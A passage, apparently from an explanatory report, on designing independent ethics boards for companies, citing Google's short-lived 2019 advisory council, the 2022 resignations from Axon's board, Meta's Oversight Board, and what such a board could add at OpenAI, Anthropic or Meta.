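Some companies have instead set up a separate ethics board of independent members. Schuett and colleagues identify five choices in designing one: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Google closed an advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of opposition to some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, kept its ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the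 board's eleven members resigned.

Axon's ethics board had members willing to object, but the company could bypass them. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, but only about what people post on Facebook and Instagram. An ethics board at an AI developer would need to hear about a release before management announced it and have the staff to examine it. Even then, it would add little at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee already has a veto. It could add more at Anthropic, whose trustees have no vote on releases, or at Meta, if Mark Zuckerberg gave it a veto he could not revoke.
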